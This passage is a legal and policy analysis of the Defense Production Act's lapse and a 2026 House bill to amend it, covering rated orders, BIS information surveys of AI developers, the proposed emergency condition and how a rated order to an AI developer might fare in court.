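The 2025 lapse didn't settle the question. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that agencies couldn't make new awards under the Act, though companies generally continued work the government had already funded. The mining company Trilogy Metals said the government couldn't buy a 10 percent stake in it until Congress renewed the Act. The blog didn't discuss the information power, and it isn't publicly known whether BIS enforced any surveys during those weeks, when a government shutdown had also sent many officials home.

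BIS's survey on 3D printing could raise the question again, because the first notices went out only 25 days before the Act's expiry date of December 11. If the Act lapses, the government could still pursue a firm that had missed a deadline before that date. A firm with a later deadline could argue that it hadn't violated anything while the Act was in force.

Refusing to answer would still be risky, because Congress might renew the Act and backdate the renewal. The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors probably couldn't punish a refusal that was lawful at the time, but BIS could demand the answers again.

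### What the House bill would change

Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. The House Financial Services Committee amended the bill and approved it 41 to 0 on April 15. As of August 13, no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it or adds its text to another law first.

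The table shows the changes that matter most to research firms.

| | The Act now | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a rated order | The president deems it necessary or appropriate | The president deems it necessary |
| Control of the civilian market | Finding of scarcity and hardship | The same finding and a declared emergency, for one year plus up to 180 days |
| Basis for demanding information | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | Necessary |
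| Information for industry studies | Information obtained to perform the study | Information essential to perform the study |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal data | No special rule | Officials may not demand it |
| Lawsuits challenging the government's actions | Generally start in a district court | Only in the D.C. Circuit |
| Expiry date | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

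The higher fine would still be small for a large AI developer. The maximum prison term would stay at one year.

The ban on demanding sensitive personal data could matter more to drug developers. The bill defines such data broadly, as identifiable information whose disclosure could cause a person substantial "harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". A company could use that definition to withhold trial patients' medical records but would still have to hand over the trial's overall results.

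The rule on lawsuits would prevent firms from choosing a favorable court. That choice can matter. A judge in San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit, for example, reached opposite results on Anthropic's supply chain label. Appeals courts also normally work from a written record instead of hearing witnesses. But the rule would apply to a firm that sues the government, so if BIS asked a district court to enforce a subpoena, the firm could presumably still raise its objections there.

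The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of officials that currently reports on the use of Title I. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to cover after considering fields that include AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum computing. It would study how those technologies could help national defense and report every year. The provision doesn't give the subcommittee power to question companies, but BIS could use its own surveys to gather information for the subcommittee.

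The bill would keep the two-year clause and still leave the information power off the list of exempt sections, so the same question would arise again in 2031.

### The emergency condition

Under the bill, the president could use certain Title I powers only to address:

- a national emergency that the president has declared
- a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act
- a public health emergency declared by the secretary of health and human services

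It is disputed which powers this would limit. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on any use of Title I. But the House committee put it in section 101(b), which covers only general control of the civilian market, so on a literal reading it wouldn't affect an ordinary rated order.

The literal reading also fits better with how the military buys things. The Pentagon's supply agency alone manages more than 300,000 rated orders, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*. It is unlikely that 41 committee members unanimously meant to make routine orders for aircraft parts depend on a declared emergency.

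Supporters of a narrower Act think presidents have stretched it too far. Grabow (2026) calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute. At a Senate hearing on renewal (video on Dailymotion), a senator urged colleagues to keep the Act "tightly tailored" to defense production, emergency preparedness and critical supply chains. An emergency condition would make the president name a specific problem, and a judge could then ask whether the order addressed it.

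Requiring an emergency declaration wouldn't address much of Grabow's complaint, which is largely about Title III subsidies. It also wouldn't fix the problems Schadlow raises in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, which include thin expertise and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's role in coordinating the Act across the government.

Another objection is that waiting for an emergency could make it harder to prepare for one. If officials expected a shortage of a drug ingredient, they might have to let it worsen before they could control the market. If the literal reading is right, though, they could still place rated orders in the meantime.

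The condition would also be easy to meet, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes a March 2026 order that clarified how officials use the Act under the national energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025. That emergency covers critical minerals, so Trump could probably have cited it for the limits BIS imposed in August on selling battery scrap abroad. The condition wouldn't have blocked the pandemic orders either, since Trump declared a national emergency before agencies placed them.

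If using Title I required a declared emergency, a president might declare one mainly for that purpose. Such declarations can also give the president powers under other laws, so the requirement could expand what the president can do. The requirement looks like a modest restraint that would mostly force the president to give a public reason.

### A repeat of the 2023 reporting duty

The bill's emergency condition limits only section 101, so it wouldn't apply to the information power. A future president could again order AI developers to report large training runs without declaring an emergency.

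Changing "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to "necessary" would help a developer more. It would remove the government's best argument for wide latitude after *Loper Bright*, so a judge could examine more closely whether the government needed each answer.

The government could probably still ask about the number of AI chips. A question about whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen would be harder to justify as essential to an industry study. Even if the government used its general power to collect information, it would have to show that it needed the answer. BIS's open-ended request for information about other security risks would be the hardest to justify.

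The developer could also leave out sensitive details about individual employees, such as the results of background checks on people with access to model weights. It would still have to describe its security measures.

The emerging technology subcommittee would help the government answer the major questions argument, because Congress would have named AI in the Act and told officials to consider studying its effects on defense. A one-time survey like the one in January 2024 would probably still be lawful, but a duty to answer open-ended questions every quarter would be harder to defend than it is now.

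### A peacetime order to an AI developer

Suppose the military placed a rated order for a year's access to a model that a developer already sells. Read literally, section 101(b) would not require a declared emergency for this order. The president would have to deem the order necessary, so the developer might object that a competitor's model would work equally well. But the bill keeps the word "deems", which leaves the judgment largely to the president.

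If a court accepted the Congressional Research Service's broader reading, the order would have to address a declared emergency. Trump has kept in force the 2015 national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. An order for a model that finds flaws in military software could plausibly address that emergency, but an order for one that drafts personnel reports probably could not.

An order to drop usage limits or retrain a model is a harder case, because the bill doesn't settle whether a firm must supply something new or whether limits on use count as regular terms of sale. The bill could weaken the developer's position by letting agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. The Congressional Research Service notes that similar waiver language elsewhere in the bill doesn't define which regulations are "relevant".

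Commerce might therefore try to waive the DPAS exceptions for unfamiliar products and regular terms when dealing with an AI developer. It would first have to show that the model was a critical technology, which the bill defines by reference to the rules on foreign takeovers. Those rules rely heavily on export-control lists, so the developer's protection could depend on whether its model appeared on one. Even after a waiver, the developer could argue that section 101 itself doesn't let the government compel a firm to make something new.
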